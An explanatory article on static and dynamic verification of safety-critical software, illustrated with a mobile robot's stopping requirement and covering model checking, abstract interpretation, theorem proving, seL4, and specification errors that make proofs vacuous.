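# Static and dynamic verification: proving all executions or observing some of them

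## What static and dynamic verification are

Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. In static verification, engineers examine the system, or a mathematical model of it, without running it. In dynamic verification, they run the system and check its behaviour against the specification. They use both on aircraft controls, railway signalling and other systems whose failure can kill people, and on autonomous mobile robots.

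A wheeled robot that drives itself across a yard must stop before it reaches an obstacle. Its range sensor measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and its controller sets the speed and applies the brakes. An engineer can look for violations of the stopping requirement by reading the controller's code, proving a theorem about speeds and distances, driving the robot at a row of boxes, or installing a program that monitors the robot as it runs.

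### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which built on committee work that began in 1980. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver a service that people can justifiably trust. Because real systems fail, it adds a second definition as a criterion, under which a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

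A failure, in their terms, is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose a programmer enters a braking strength that is correct only on dry ground. That number is a fault, and it stays dormant while the yard is dry. One wet morning, a crate is in the robot's way, and the controller calculates that the robot needs half a metre to stop when it needs a metre. The wrong distance in the controller's memory is an error. It leads to a failure if the robot hits the crate, but not if someone moves the crate in time.

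A dormant fault can remain undetected through extensive testing. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults left in large, complex software are elusive, meaning they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which engineers struggle to reproduce.

The same taxonomy lists four means of achieving dependability. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, for instance through a strongly typed programming language. Fault tolerance avoids failures despite faults, as when a second sensor triggers the brakes after the first has misread. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults, and fault forecasting estimates how many remain and their likely consequences.

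Verification, the first step of fault removal, checks whether the system satisfies a given condition. If it does not, engineers diagnose the fault responsible, correct it, and verify the system again, because a correction can introduce a new fault.

### Running the system or leaving it at rest

Avižienis and colleagues classify verification techniques by whether they exercise the system. Static techniques do not, and many of them examine the system itself. People read through the code together in inspections and walk-throughs. Compilers check the code, and other programs measure its complexity, search it for security vulnerabilities or trace how data flow through it. Abstract interpretation analyses the system using ranges or other summaries of values in place of the values themselves. Theorem proving constructs a mathematical proof that the system has some property. Model checking is also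 static, but it works on a model of the system's behaviour, usually a set of states with transitions between them, which a program searches for violations.

The two dynamic methods are testing and symbolic execution. In testing, the engineer supplies actual inputs and needs a way to decide whether each outcome is acceptable. Symbolic execution replaces actual inputs with symbols that stand for any value.

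This division is easy to apply and useful in practice. Static work can start before there is anything to run, while only dynamic work involves the real processor, sensor and ground. Judging how much a given technique establishes also requires a definition of what the techniques are about.

### Executions and specifications

An execution is one run of a system, described as the sequence of states it passes through. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every execution as an infinite sequence, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property is a set of executions, and a program has the property if every execution it can produce is in the set. A specification defines the set of acceptable executions.

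Some properties forbid a bad thing. Alpern and Schneider call such a property a safety property, and what marks it is that every violation shows in a finite run. Write σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any infinite continuation. Then P is a safety property if, for every σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β.

"The robot never touches an obstacle while moving" is a safety property because the first such contact violates it, and nothing the robot does later can undo the violation.

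A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. Any finite sequence of states α can still be extended by some continuation β so that the whole run satisfies the property P, or αβ ∈ P. "The robot eventually reaches the loading dock" is a liveness property. A robot that never leaves its charger violates it, though it satisfies the requirement about obstacles. Most useful specifications therefore combine safety and liveness requirements, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

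To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever, such as the number of waypoints still to visit.

The distinction between safety and liveness matters even more in dynamic verification, which only observes executions. A finite observation can show that a system violated a safety property but not a liveness property, since the robot might still reach the dock later. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding a deadline. "The robot reaches the dock within two minutes" is a safety property, because a finite run can show that two minutes passed without the robot arriving.

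"Safety" has another meaning in this field. As an attribute of dependability, it means the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense need not concern harm. For example, "the log file never exceeds one gigabyte" is a safety property.

### Every execution or the observed ones

A second way to divide verification is by the scope of the result. Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* starts from the usual contrast. Static analysis covers all the behaviours that might arise at run time, but typically loses some detail. Dynamic analysis gives exact information about the observed runs, which may not be typical of later runs.

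The best-known statement of the contrast comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. At a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, Alan Perlis argued that a number of properly studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem. Dijkstra replied: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." (The exchange appears in *CbyC and unit testing*, a message to a mailing list on system safety.)

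Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, repeated the remark at greater length and argued for it. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ pairs of factors, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but users need every one to be right because nobody knows in advance which ones they will ask for. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only sample, and the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness must take the mechanism's internal structure into account.

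A static analysis that covers every execution must keep track of a vast number of possible states, so it normally describes them loosely. Suppose an analyser records that the robot's speed lies between 0 and 2 metres per second and its distance from the obstacle between 0.2 and 10 metres, but not which speeds occur at which distances. It must then allow for a robot moving at full speed 0.2 metres from the obstacle, even if the controller never lets that happen. Such a description, called an over-approximation, includes every real execution and possibly some impossible ones. A reported collision that only an impossible execution could produce is a false alarm.

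An analysis is sound if it never declares a system correct when some modelled execution violates the specification. In *Soundness and Completeness*, Meyer describes a sound analysis as one that rejects every violation, and a complete analysis as one that accepts everything acceptable and so raises no false alarms. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no analysis can be both sound and complete for all programs on any sufficiently interesting question. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analyser that rejects every program is sound. Meyer thinks missing an error is generally worse than raising a false alarm, but adds that people soon abandon a tool if its useful reports are hard to find among irrelevant ones.

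What counts as unsound also depends on what the analysis is used for. In one of Meyer's examples, an analyser wrongly declares some code unreachable. This is a false alarm if the tool warns programmers about bad style, but it is unsound in a compiler that deletes unreachable code, because the compiler will remove something the program needs.

### Where the two divisions part

The division between static and dynamic techniques does not always match the division between covering every execution and covering only a few. A code walk-through, for example, is static, but it guarantees nothing because its result depends on what the reviewers happen to notice.

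Automatic static tools can also miss some executions. According to Ernst, LCLint, which looks for memory errors in program text, considers only executions that run each loop at most once. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they knew of made deliberately unsound choices. Developers leave out language features that are hard to analyse, such as commands that build and run new code during execution, because handling them soundly would make the analysis too slow or too imprecise to use.

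The omissions can be large. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call graph soundness in Android static analysis*, ran 13 static tools and one dynamic analysis on 1,000 Android apps. On average, the static tools missed 61% of the methods (named blocks of code) that ran during the dynamic analysis. This figure should not be applied to control software, because apps built around external frameworks are hard for such tools to analyze and a robot's braking loop ought to be much easier. But the result does show that a tool doesn't cover all executions just because it never runs the program.

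Testing can sometimes cover every possible execution. If Dijkstra's multiplier took 8-bit integers, there would be 65,536 pairs of factors, and trying them all at 20 microseconds each would take 1.3 seconds. Ernst notes that a dynamic analysis is sound if it observes every possible execution, including every possible interaction with the environment. If the multiplier's answer also depended on its temperature or on the previous multiplication, those 65,536 tests would no longer be exhaustive.

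Symbolic execution fits the scheme worst. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a short function that takes two integers, a and b, and ends in an assertion, a condition that must hold at that point. The engine treats a and b as symbols instead of giving them values. At each branch, it follows both paths and records the condition under which a real run would take each. At the assertion, it uses a constraint solver to check whether any values meet the recorded conditions and make the assertion fail. On one path, failure requires 2(a + b) − 4 = 0 with a ≠ 0 and b = 0, and the solver finds a = 2, b = 0. Random testing would almost certainly miss that pair, since each integer can take 2³² values.

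A symbolic execution engine that explored every path would find all the failing inputs and report no others. This is seldom possible for sizable programs, because each branch can double the number of paths. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) reviews ways to discard unpromising paths and try the most likely ones first, which lessen this problem but don't eliminate it. Symbolic execution therefore usually covers large classes of inputs at a time but still misses some inputs.

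Monitoring a robot in service is dynamic verification, since a program checks the current execution against a specification. But when the monitor finds something wrong, the urgent response is to brake, and nobody can repair the code first. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly list error detection during service, and the software monitors that support it, under fault tolerance. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, describes a robot architecture in which such a component compares each request from the higher-level software with the robot's current state and a set of rules, and rejects requests that break the rules. Rackham, a tour-guide robot at a space museum in Toulouse, ran on that architecture. If developers later study the rejected requests to find a bug, the monitoring also contributes to fault removal.

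| Technique | Does the system run? | Executions that the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Code walk-through | No | None for certain |
| Theorem proving or sound static analysis | No | All that the model allows |
| Static analysis with deliberate gaps | No | Many, but not those that depend on what the tool leaves out |
| Testing with selected inputs | Yes | Those that the tester ran |
| Exhaustive testing of a small input space | Yes | All, if nothing but those inputs affects the outcome |
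| Symbolic execution | Yes, on symbols | All that follow the explored paths |
| Monitoring in service | Yes | The one under way, up to the present |

### Verification and validation

Verification takes the specification as given. Avižienis and colleagues, like many engineers, use "validation" to mean checking whether the specification is the right one. The standards use the word differently. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic and programmable systems, validation means demonstrating, before or after installation, that the safety-related system meets its safety requirements specification. Verification means demonstrating, for each phase of development, that the results meet the requirements set for that phase.

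*Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a chapter on these definitions, identifies a case that they do not name, in which the software meets its specification but still does the wrong thing in circumstances the specification does not cover. Suppose the specification requires the robot to stop before anything its range sensor detects. If the robot comes to a flight of steps leading down, the sensor, which points straight ahead, detects nothing, and the robot drives over the edge while complying with its specification. A proof of compliance would be correct but would not reveal the omission. A trial in the real yard might reveal it, but only if somebody drove the robot towards the steps.

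### Why open surroundings make both harder

A factory can put a robot behind a fence and control what comes near it, but a robot in a yard, a street or a hospital corridor has no such protection. According to Lussier and colleagues, robotics took up the notion of robustness because conditions in open environments vary greatly. They distinguish adverse situations mentioned in a specification from those that nobody expected. For the stopping robot, the first group might include wet ground and a sloping ramp, and the second might include a dog that runs towards the robot as it brakes.

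A proof about stopping can cover every combination of speed and distance that its model allows. But a person has to write that model, and if it assumes that every obstacle stands still, the proof doesn't apply to a running dog. A tester can use a real ramp and real wet leaves, but can try only a small share of the possible combinations of conditions. Ten conditions with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations. Trying each one once, at one minute per run, would take more than 18 years, even without varying when the dog starts to run.

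The robot's own software adds to the difficulty. Lussier and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that selects and carries out actions using functions such as planning, recognising situations and diagnosing errors, and that may also learn. A slight change in the surroundings can lead such software to choose a different plan, and the resulting execution can be quite different from the one the tester saw.

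Avižienis and colleagues use "coverage", in its broadest sense, to mean how well the situations considered during analysis represent those the system will encounter in operation. They write that checking this precisely would require a command of the technology and of the system's intended use that far exceeds what is generally achievable. They apply this both to the assumptions behind a design and to the criteria testers use to choose inputs.

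## How a proof covers every execution

A tester can drive the robot at a row of boxes from a few distances and at a few speeds, but a proof has to cover every distance, every speed and runs of any length. No tool can work out without human help, for every program and specification, whether all executions are acceptable, so each of the three main methods of static verification has a different limitation. Model checking handles only finite models, abstract interpretation raises false alarms, and deductive proof needs people to supply the main ideas.

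### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given semantic property, unless the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. A semantic property depends on what a program does when it runs. Whether a program stops on every input is semantic, but whether it contains an if-statement is a property of its text, and any compiler can check it.

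The theorem builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H always answered this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. D runs forever if H returns yes and stops if H returns no. If D stops when run on its own text, H must have returned no, and if D runs forever, H must have returned yes. H is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm exists.

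By the same argument, no tool can decide, for every possible controller, whether it ever drives the robot into a wall one metre ahead. For any program Q, we can write a controller that keeps the brakes on while it runs Q to the end, then drives forward at full speed. This controller hits the wall if and only if Q stops, so a tool that could decide every case would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

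Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular controller is correct. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an algorithm could in principle check them all, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

Lecture notes from the University of Oregon compare methods by whether they are automatic, sound and complete. Model checking is all three, but only for finite models. Assisted proving, in which a person guides a theorem prover, is sound but not automatic.

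### Model checking

Suppose the robot's decision logic measures distance in half-metre cells and sets the speed to 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. If the obstacle is at least three cells away, the logic may raise the speed by one, lower it by one or leave it unchanged, depending on the route planner's request. If the obstacle is nearer, the logic must lower the speed by one, or keep the robot still if it has already stopped. The robot then moves at the new speed. It starts at rest, six cells from the obstacle.

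A state of this model is a pair (distance, speed), and there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. A model checker begins at (6, 0) and computes every state that the robot can reach in one step, which gives (6, 0) again and (5, 1). From (5, 1) it finds (5, 0), (4, 1) and (3, 2). It continues in this way, skipping states it has already visited, and on the fourth step it finds (0, 1), where the robot has hit the obstacle. It then prints the path that led there:

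(6, 0) → (5, 1) → (3, 2) → (1, 2) → (0, 1)

This path is a counterexample that shows the fault. The logic let the robot keep its top speed when it was three cells from the obstacle, which left one cell in which to stop. If a tester's planner never requested more than one cell per step, the tester would have seen the robot stop at least two cells short of the obstacle every time.

An engineer can correct the logic by raising the limit from three cells to four. The search now finds 13 reachable states, none with distance 0, and then runs out of new ones. The corrected robot still has infinitely many executions, because the planner can hold it in place for any number of steps before letting it move. Each one visits only states among those 13, so the result covers every execution of the model.

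A model checker can also find violations of liveness properties. In a finite model, an execution that never reaches the loading dock must eventually repeat a state, so the checker looks for a reachable loop that avoids the dock. If the example had a liveness requirement, the loop from (6, 0) to itself would violate it, because a planner that never requests movement leaves the robot there.

The trouble with this method is the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten such robots, each with its own obstacle, have 21¹⁰ joint states, or nearly 17 trillion. Engineers call this state explosion. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to software testing partly because formal methods were so hard to scale, reviews the ways around it:

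- Symmetry reduction treats states as equal if they differ only in which identical component is which. For the ten robots it leaves about 30 million states. It saves much less if the components stand in a ring, and nothing if the system has no symmetry.
- Partial-order reduction skips different orderings of independent events when the order makes no difference. The number of remaining states usually still grows exponentially.
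- Symbolic methods describe large sets of states by formulas instead of listing them. They have extended model checking by orders of magnitude, but small changes in how an engineer writes the model can make them much slower.
- Abstraction discards detail to make the model smaller, and brings back false alarms.

Many decision problems in robotics are small enough for model checking. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists studies that applied model checking to pilotless aircraft, an autonomous rover and swarms of foraging robots. These models usually leave out continuous motion or divide it into cells, as the example does. That is reasonable for checking which task a robot takes up next, but half-metre jumps describe braking poorly.

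### Every obstacle layout within bounds

The robot in the example faced one obstacle at a known starting distance. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues asked whether a fixed mission plan for a drone is safe for every arrangement of its surroundings, within stated limits. Mission planners normally test such plans by simulating some of the possible layouts, so they can miss an unsafe one.

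In their model, a drone moves in steps through a bounded three-dimensional space while its battery runs down. The mission passes from an initial state through navigation states to landing. A separate emergency state represents failure, when the drone can no longer recover safely. The model also includes altitude limits and a limited number of obstacles and no-fly zones.

The positions of these obstacles and zones are unknowns, as is the drone's path. The framework turns the rules of motion, the limits on the surroundings and the statement "the mission violates a requirement" into one set of logical and arithmetical conditions. It then passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that make all of them true. Symbolic execution uses the same kind of solver to find failing inputs.

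If the solver finds values, they describe a layout and a failed flight through it, which an engineer can replay and study. If it reports that no values exist, no layout within the bounds can make the mission fail in the model. Simulating every layout would take far too long, just as trying every pair of factors would for Dijkstra's multiplier. The solver doesn't need to, because one step of reasoning, such as "this obstacle is too far from the route to matter", can rule out a huge number of layouts at once.

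The proof covers only executions within the model's bounds. If the model allows five obstacles, a sixth may still cause a failure, and so may a longer flight than the model allows. This may be acceptable for a warehouse with a known number of shelves, but a yard that people walk through has no obvious limit on the number of obstacles.

### Abstract interpretation

Control programs compute with numbers that have too many possible values for anyone to list every state. An analyser that uses abstract interpretation tracks a set of possible values for each variable instead of a single value. The simplest sets are intervals. If x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d], then x + y lies in [a + c, b + d] and x − y lies in [a − d, b − c]. Where two branches of the program meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains the results of both. Each rule may include impossible values but never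 omits a possible one, so the intervals contain every value that a real execution can produce.

The analyser goes through a loop repeatedly until the interval stops changing. Suppose the controller starts with a speed of 0 and, in every cycle, adds 0.5 m/s if the speed is below 2 m/s. The analyser begins with [0, 0], and the next four passes give [0, 0.5], [0, 1], [0, 1.5] and [0, 2]. The last interval contains speeds that no execution produces, such as 1.9 m/s. Because 1.9 is below 2, the analyser has to allow for 2.4, and the upper bound rises to 2.5. Another pass changes nothing, so the analysis ends, having shown that the speed never exceeds 2.5 m/s.

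The true maximum is 2 m/s. If the specification sets a limit of 3 m/s, the analyser has proved that the program respects it for any number of cycles. If the limit is 2.2 m/s, the analyser raises a false alarm. Some loops, such as one that counts to a billion, would take too many passes to analyse this way. When a bound keeps growing, analysers therefore replace it with infinity, which is called "widening". This makes the analysis finish but loses still more precision.

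A common source of false alarms is that intervals don't record how variables relate to each other. Let x be a reading from the range sensor, between 0 and 10 metres. The value of x − x is always 0, but the rule for subtraction gives

[0, 10] − [0, 10] = [0 − 10, 10 − 0] = [−10, 10].

Code equivalent to x − x is common in real programs. Suppose that at start-up, the robot's controller copies the first reading into a variable called "previous". It then subtracts "previous" from the reading and stops with a sensor error if the difference exceeds 5 metres. The difference is always 0, but the analyser calculates the range [−10, 10] and warns that the robot may fail to start.

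An analyser that also tracks the differences between pairs of variables could determine that the reading and "previous" are equal, and would not report a violation. But a thousand variables form 499,500 pairs, so the added precision takes more time and memory. Some tools add detail only where necessary. When such a tool reports a violation, it checks whether the original program can follow the reported path. If not, it refines the description just enough to exclude that path and tries again. Donaldson calls this great when it works, but the loop may keep producing refinements forever without reaching a proof.

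### Deductive proof with an invariant

The interval that the analyser found for the speed is an invariant because it contains the speed at the start and each pass through the loop keeps the speed inside it. Deductive proof also uses mathematical induction, but it lets a person choose any invariant that can be written down, including one that relates speed to distance. A theorem prover then checks the argument.

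Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, did this for a robot like the one in the yard. They describe the robot as a hybrid system, in which a controller makes separate decisions while the robot moves continuously between them. Their notation for such systems is the hybrid program. Reduced to a straight line, with a stationary obstacle at distance d, their model is:

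((a := −b ∪ (?v = 0; a := 0) ∪ (?safe; a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})∗

A semicolon means "and then", and ∪ means that either alternative may happen. A question mark introduces a test, so a run can continue past ?v = 0 only if the robot is at rest. The controller can always brake with deceleration b, can stay put if the robot has stopped, and can accelerate at A if a condition called "safe" holds. The braces contain differential equations for the motion, with a prime for the rate of change. Braking cannot make the robot roll backwards, so v ≥ 0, and the controller must run again within ε seconds. The star repeats everything any number of times.

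The model doesn't specify which option the controller takes when several are allowed. A proof about the model therefore applies to every controller that accelerates only when "safe" holds, whether it accelerates rarely or at every opportunity.

To state what the robot must do, Mitsch and colleagues use differential dynamic logic, in which [α]G means that G is true after every run of the hybrid program α. The requirement is

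v = 0 ∧ d > 0 → [robot] d > 0.

In words, a robot that starts at rest away from the obstacle never touches it. A run may end after any number of cycles and at any moment within a cycle, so "after every run" includes every instant of the drive.

The condition d > 0 is not strong enough to serve as the invariant. A robot doing 2 m/s one centimetre from a wall satisfies it but is about to crash. The invariant has to require that the robot can still stop. Braking from speed v at deceleration b takes a distance of v²/(2b), so the natural choice is

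v² < 2bd.

This holds at the start, when v = 0 and d > 0. It also implies d > 0, because v² is never negative. (With ≤ in place of <, the robot could stop with its bumper against the obstacle.) The proof must still show that each of the controller's options preserves it.

If the robot stays put, nothing changes. If it brakes for t seconds, its speed falls to v − bt and the distance shrinks to d − vt + bt²/2. Multiplying out gives

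2b(d − vt + bt²/2) − (v − bt)² = 2bd − v².

Braking does not change the margin between the two sides of the invariant, so a robot that could stop in time when it began to brake can still do so at every later moment.

If the robot accelerates, its speed after t seconds is v + At and the distance is d − vt − At²/2. The invariant then requires

(v + At)² < 2b(d − vt − At²/2)

for every t up to ε. The left side never falls as t increases and the right side never rises, so it is enough to check the end of the cycle, t = ε. Dividing by 2b and rearranging gives

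d > (v + Aε)²/(2b) + vε + Aε²/2.

The first term equals v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv). Collecting terms produces the condition that the model calls "safe":

d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

By induction, the invariant holds through every cycle of every run, and so the robot never touches the obstacle.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s², accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its braking distance is 0.5 metres, but it can safely accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 0.654 metres away. In one cycle of acceleration it would cover 0.1025 metres and reach 1.05 m/s, and it would then need another 0.551 metres to stop. A programmer who considered only the braking distance might let the robot accelerate at 0.51 metres from the obstacle. The robot would then hit it at about 0.54 m/s, even if it braked fully from its next decision onwards.

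The theorem holds for all positive values of b and ε and all non-negative values of A, so an engineer who fits better brakes can put the new value of b into the formula without a new proof. Trials with one robot, however many, would not justify using the formula for a robot with different brakes.

Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to carry out the full proof in two dimensions, for a robot that drives along arcs. The equations for curved motion are awkward to solve exactly, so the proof shows that the robot stays inside a square that grows with the distance it could have travelled. This over-approximation makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be. In one of their examples, a robot at 4 m/s with a reaction time of one second drives twice around a circle with a circumference of 2 metres. It never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it began, but the first condition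 requires at least 4 metres of clearance. They then proved safety under a looser condition that measures how far the obstacle is from the circle.

### Obstacles that move

The original requirement is impossible to meet when obstacles move, since somebody can always walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove what they call passive safety, meaning the robot is never moving when a collision occurs. They assume only that obstacles never exceed a known speed V. An obstacle may change direction at any time, even between two of the robot controller's decisions.

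The required distance grows by the distance that the obstacle can cover before the robot has stopped:

V(ε + (v + Aε)/b).

For the example robot, this adds 1.15 metres to the required clearance for every metre per second of the obstacle's speed. If people may approach at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the robot needs 2.38 metres of clearance before it may accelerate.

Passive safety still allows a robot to stop directly in front of a forklift that has no room to brake. Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave enough room for the other party to react and stop. If that party has reaction time τ and braking strength b_o, this adds V²/(2b_o) + τV to the required distance. The proof must show both that every run of the robot leaves this room and that the obstacle then has at least one way to stop without a collision.

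Another version covers a robot that can see only part of its surroundings. The robot must always be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its path, and anything that comes from outside that area is responsible for avoiding the robot.

Mitsch and colleagues also prove passive safety with imperfect sensors and brakes, provided the errors have known limits. The table applies their conditions to the example robot at 1 m/s.

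| Situation | Distance needed before accelerating |
|---|---|
| Stationary obstacle, perfect information | 0.65 m |
| Position measurement wrong by up to 0.1 m | 0.75 m |
| Speed measurement wrong by up to 0.1 m/s | 0.77 m |
| Brakes may deliver only half their nominal strength | 1.21 m |
| Obstacle may approach at up to 1.5 m/s | 2.38 m |
| The same, leaving room for an obstacle that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 1.5 m/s² | 3.88 m |

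In the wet yard, the robot needed a metre to stop, but its controller calculated half a metre. If an engineer sets the figure for weak brakes to allow for this, the proof covers wet ground, but the robot then keeps nearly twice as far from everything on dry ground too. If the robot has to allow for fast-moving obstacles in a narrow corridor, the condition may rule out every speed above zero.

A robot that never moves satisfies every safety theorem in the paper, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove liveness properties. One theorem guarantees that the robot reaches a waypoint on a straight lane before a deadline, if the deadline leaves enough time to speed up, cover the distance, stop and react once. If the example robot starts 10 metres away and approaches at 0.5 m/s, the guarantee holds for any deadline longer than 21.6 seconds. These proofs need stronger assumptions than the safety proofs.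 The theorem about crossing an intersection assumes that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, because it could otherwise stop in the middle and block the robot forever.

### The cost of proof

The robot's invariant has two variables and fits on one line. Software usually needs many more invariants, and for a long time this made complete proofs extremely rare. *Software Testing and Analysis* (Pezzè and Young, 2008) defines correctness as consistency with a specification in all circumstances, and says that engineers almost never achieve it for nontrivial specifications.

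In 2009, researchers completed such a proof for seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group responsible for it, the proof covered 7,500 of those lines and left out the code that starts the machine and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. It took about twenty person-years, nearly half of which went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

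Most of the work went into invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages. The team proved more than 150 of them, for example that every reference the kernel might follow leads to an object of the expected type. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification was properly under way. Verification found another 144, many of them simple typing mistakes.

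Changing a verified program also takes a lot of work. When the seL4 developers added a new way for programs to reply to messages, they altered less than 5% of the code but needed about a person-year to repair the proof, because the change broke invariants that other parts relied on. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. CompCert, a verified compiler, has 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler code, a ratio of about five to one, compared with more than twenty to one for seL4.

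Partly automatic verifiers such as Dafny reduce the labour. The programmer writes the specification and the invariants, and an SMT solver fills in the steps between them. But the solver relies on rules of thumb, so even renaming a variable can break a proof that previously worked. Donaldson reports that engineers on a verified authorization system at Amazon Web Services had to delay releases because of such failures.

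AI agents have since greatly reduced the cost of writing proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used them to verify xv6, a 6,657-line operating system kernel, in 102 days. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that agents made this kind of assurance 20 to 40 times cheaper for a collection of security software. Donaldson expects less change in fully automatic verification, because even a very capable language model can't shrink a system's state space.

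## What a proof takes on trust

Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robot, modeled as a set of equations, never touches a stationary obstacle, at any speed the rules allow and in runs of any length. To conclude anything about the physical robot, an engineer needs further assumptions, and no theorem prover can check all of them.

### The conditional form of the guarantee

A property is a set of executions, so we can write the whole guarantee with sets. Let R be the executions that the real system can produce, M those that the model allows, S those that the specification accepts, and W those that people actually find acceptable. People care about R ⊆ W, which follows from the chain

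R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ W.

R ⊆ M means that the model includes every real behaviour. When a proof tool succeeds, it reports that M ⊆ S, which is true if the tool is sound. Together, these two inclusions imply that no real execution violates the specification. S ⊆ W means that the specification allows nothing people meant to forbid.

Only M ⊆ S is a purely mathematical claim. Nobody has a complete list of what a real robot can do or what its users would find unacceptable, so engineers have to support the other two links with measurements, reviews and tests. An over-approximation, such as a model in which the brakes deliver "at least b" instead of "exactly b", makes R ⊆ M easier to satisfy but M ⊆ S harder to prove.

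If one of the outer links fails, the theorem is still true, but it no longer supports a conclusion about the system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make a similar point in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for a company that sells verification services. They say a machine-checked proof shows that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms, but not that the model matches the program or that the theorem expresses what people want.

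The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, the model of the hardware and surroundings, the proof tool, and any unproved program between the proved code and the processor.

### Specifications that accept too much

Amazon Web Services (AWS) maintains aws-c-common, a C library that supplies basic data structures to other AWS software. AWS engineers wrote 169 "unit proofs" to verify more than 20,000 lines of code. A unit proof is a small C program, much like the ones testers write to feed inputs to a function. It leaves the inputs unspecified, states some assumptions about them, calls the function and asserts what must be true afterwards. A bounded model checker then searches inputs up to a fixed size for any that meet the assumptions but break an assertion.

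Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year re-examining this work with other tools and described the results in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021). They moved all 169 proofs to a second bounded model checker and 153 of them to a symbolic execution engine, and adapted 146 for random testing. They found no new bugs in the library, but they found several errors in the specifications. After they reported these errors, AWS reviewed its existing proofs and fixed many similar problems.

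One specification in the AWS proofs defined a valid byte buffer incorrectly. A buffer may lack memory only if its capacity is zero, but the specification checked the length of the buffer's contents instead, so it accepted an empty buffer with a stated capacity of a hundred bytes and no memory. Other assumptions in the proofs happened to exclude such buffers, so the mistake had no visible effect.

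Another proof was vacuous, meaning that it succeeded because there was nothing to check. In simplified form, it asserted a condition only in runs where a < b − 5 and a ≥ b + 5. No values of a and b satisfy both, so no run reached the assertion, and the model checker would have accepted any condition in its place. AWS's code coverage checks did not reveal the error, which may have been there for several years. Priya and colleagues found it by checking whether some run can reach each assertion, but they write that they don't know what errors remain.

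A simple misunderstanding could make the robot's proof vacuous. Suppose one engineer writes the assumption b > 0, because b is the strength of the brakes, and another, who records deceleration as a negative number, adds b < 0. No value of b satisfies both, so the prover would accept the stopping theorem even for a controller that never brakes. One precaution is to try to prove something false, such as 1 = 2, from the same assumptions. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other.

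Language models that translate statements into formal notation can introduce such contradictions too. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a 2026 benchmark that tests translators on deliberately wrong steps. One of these steps was "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51", when the right answer is 45. The translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false statement became provable.

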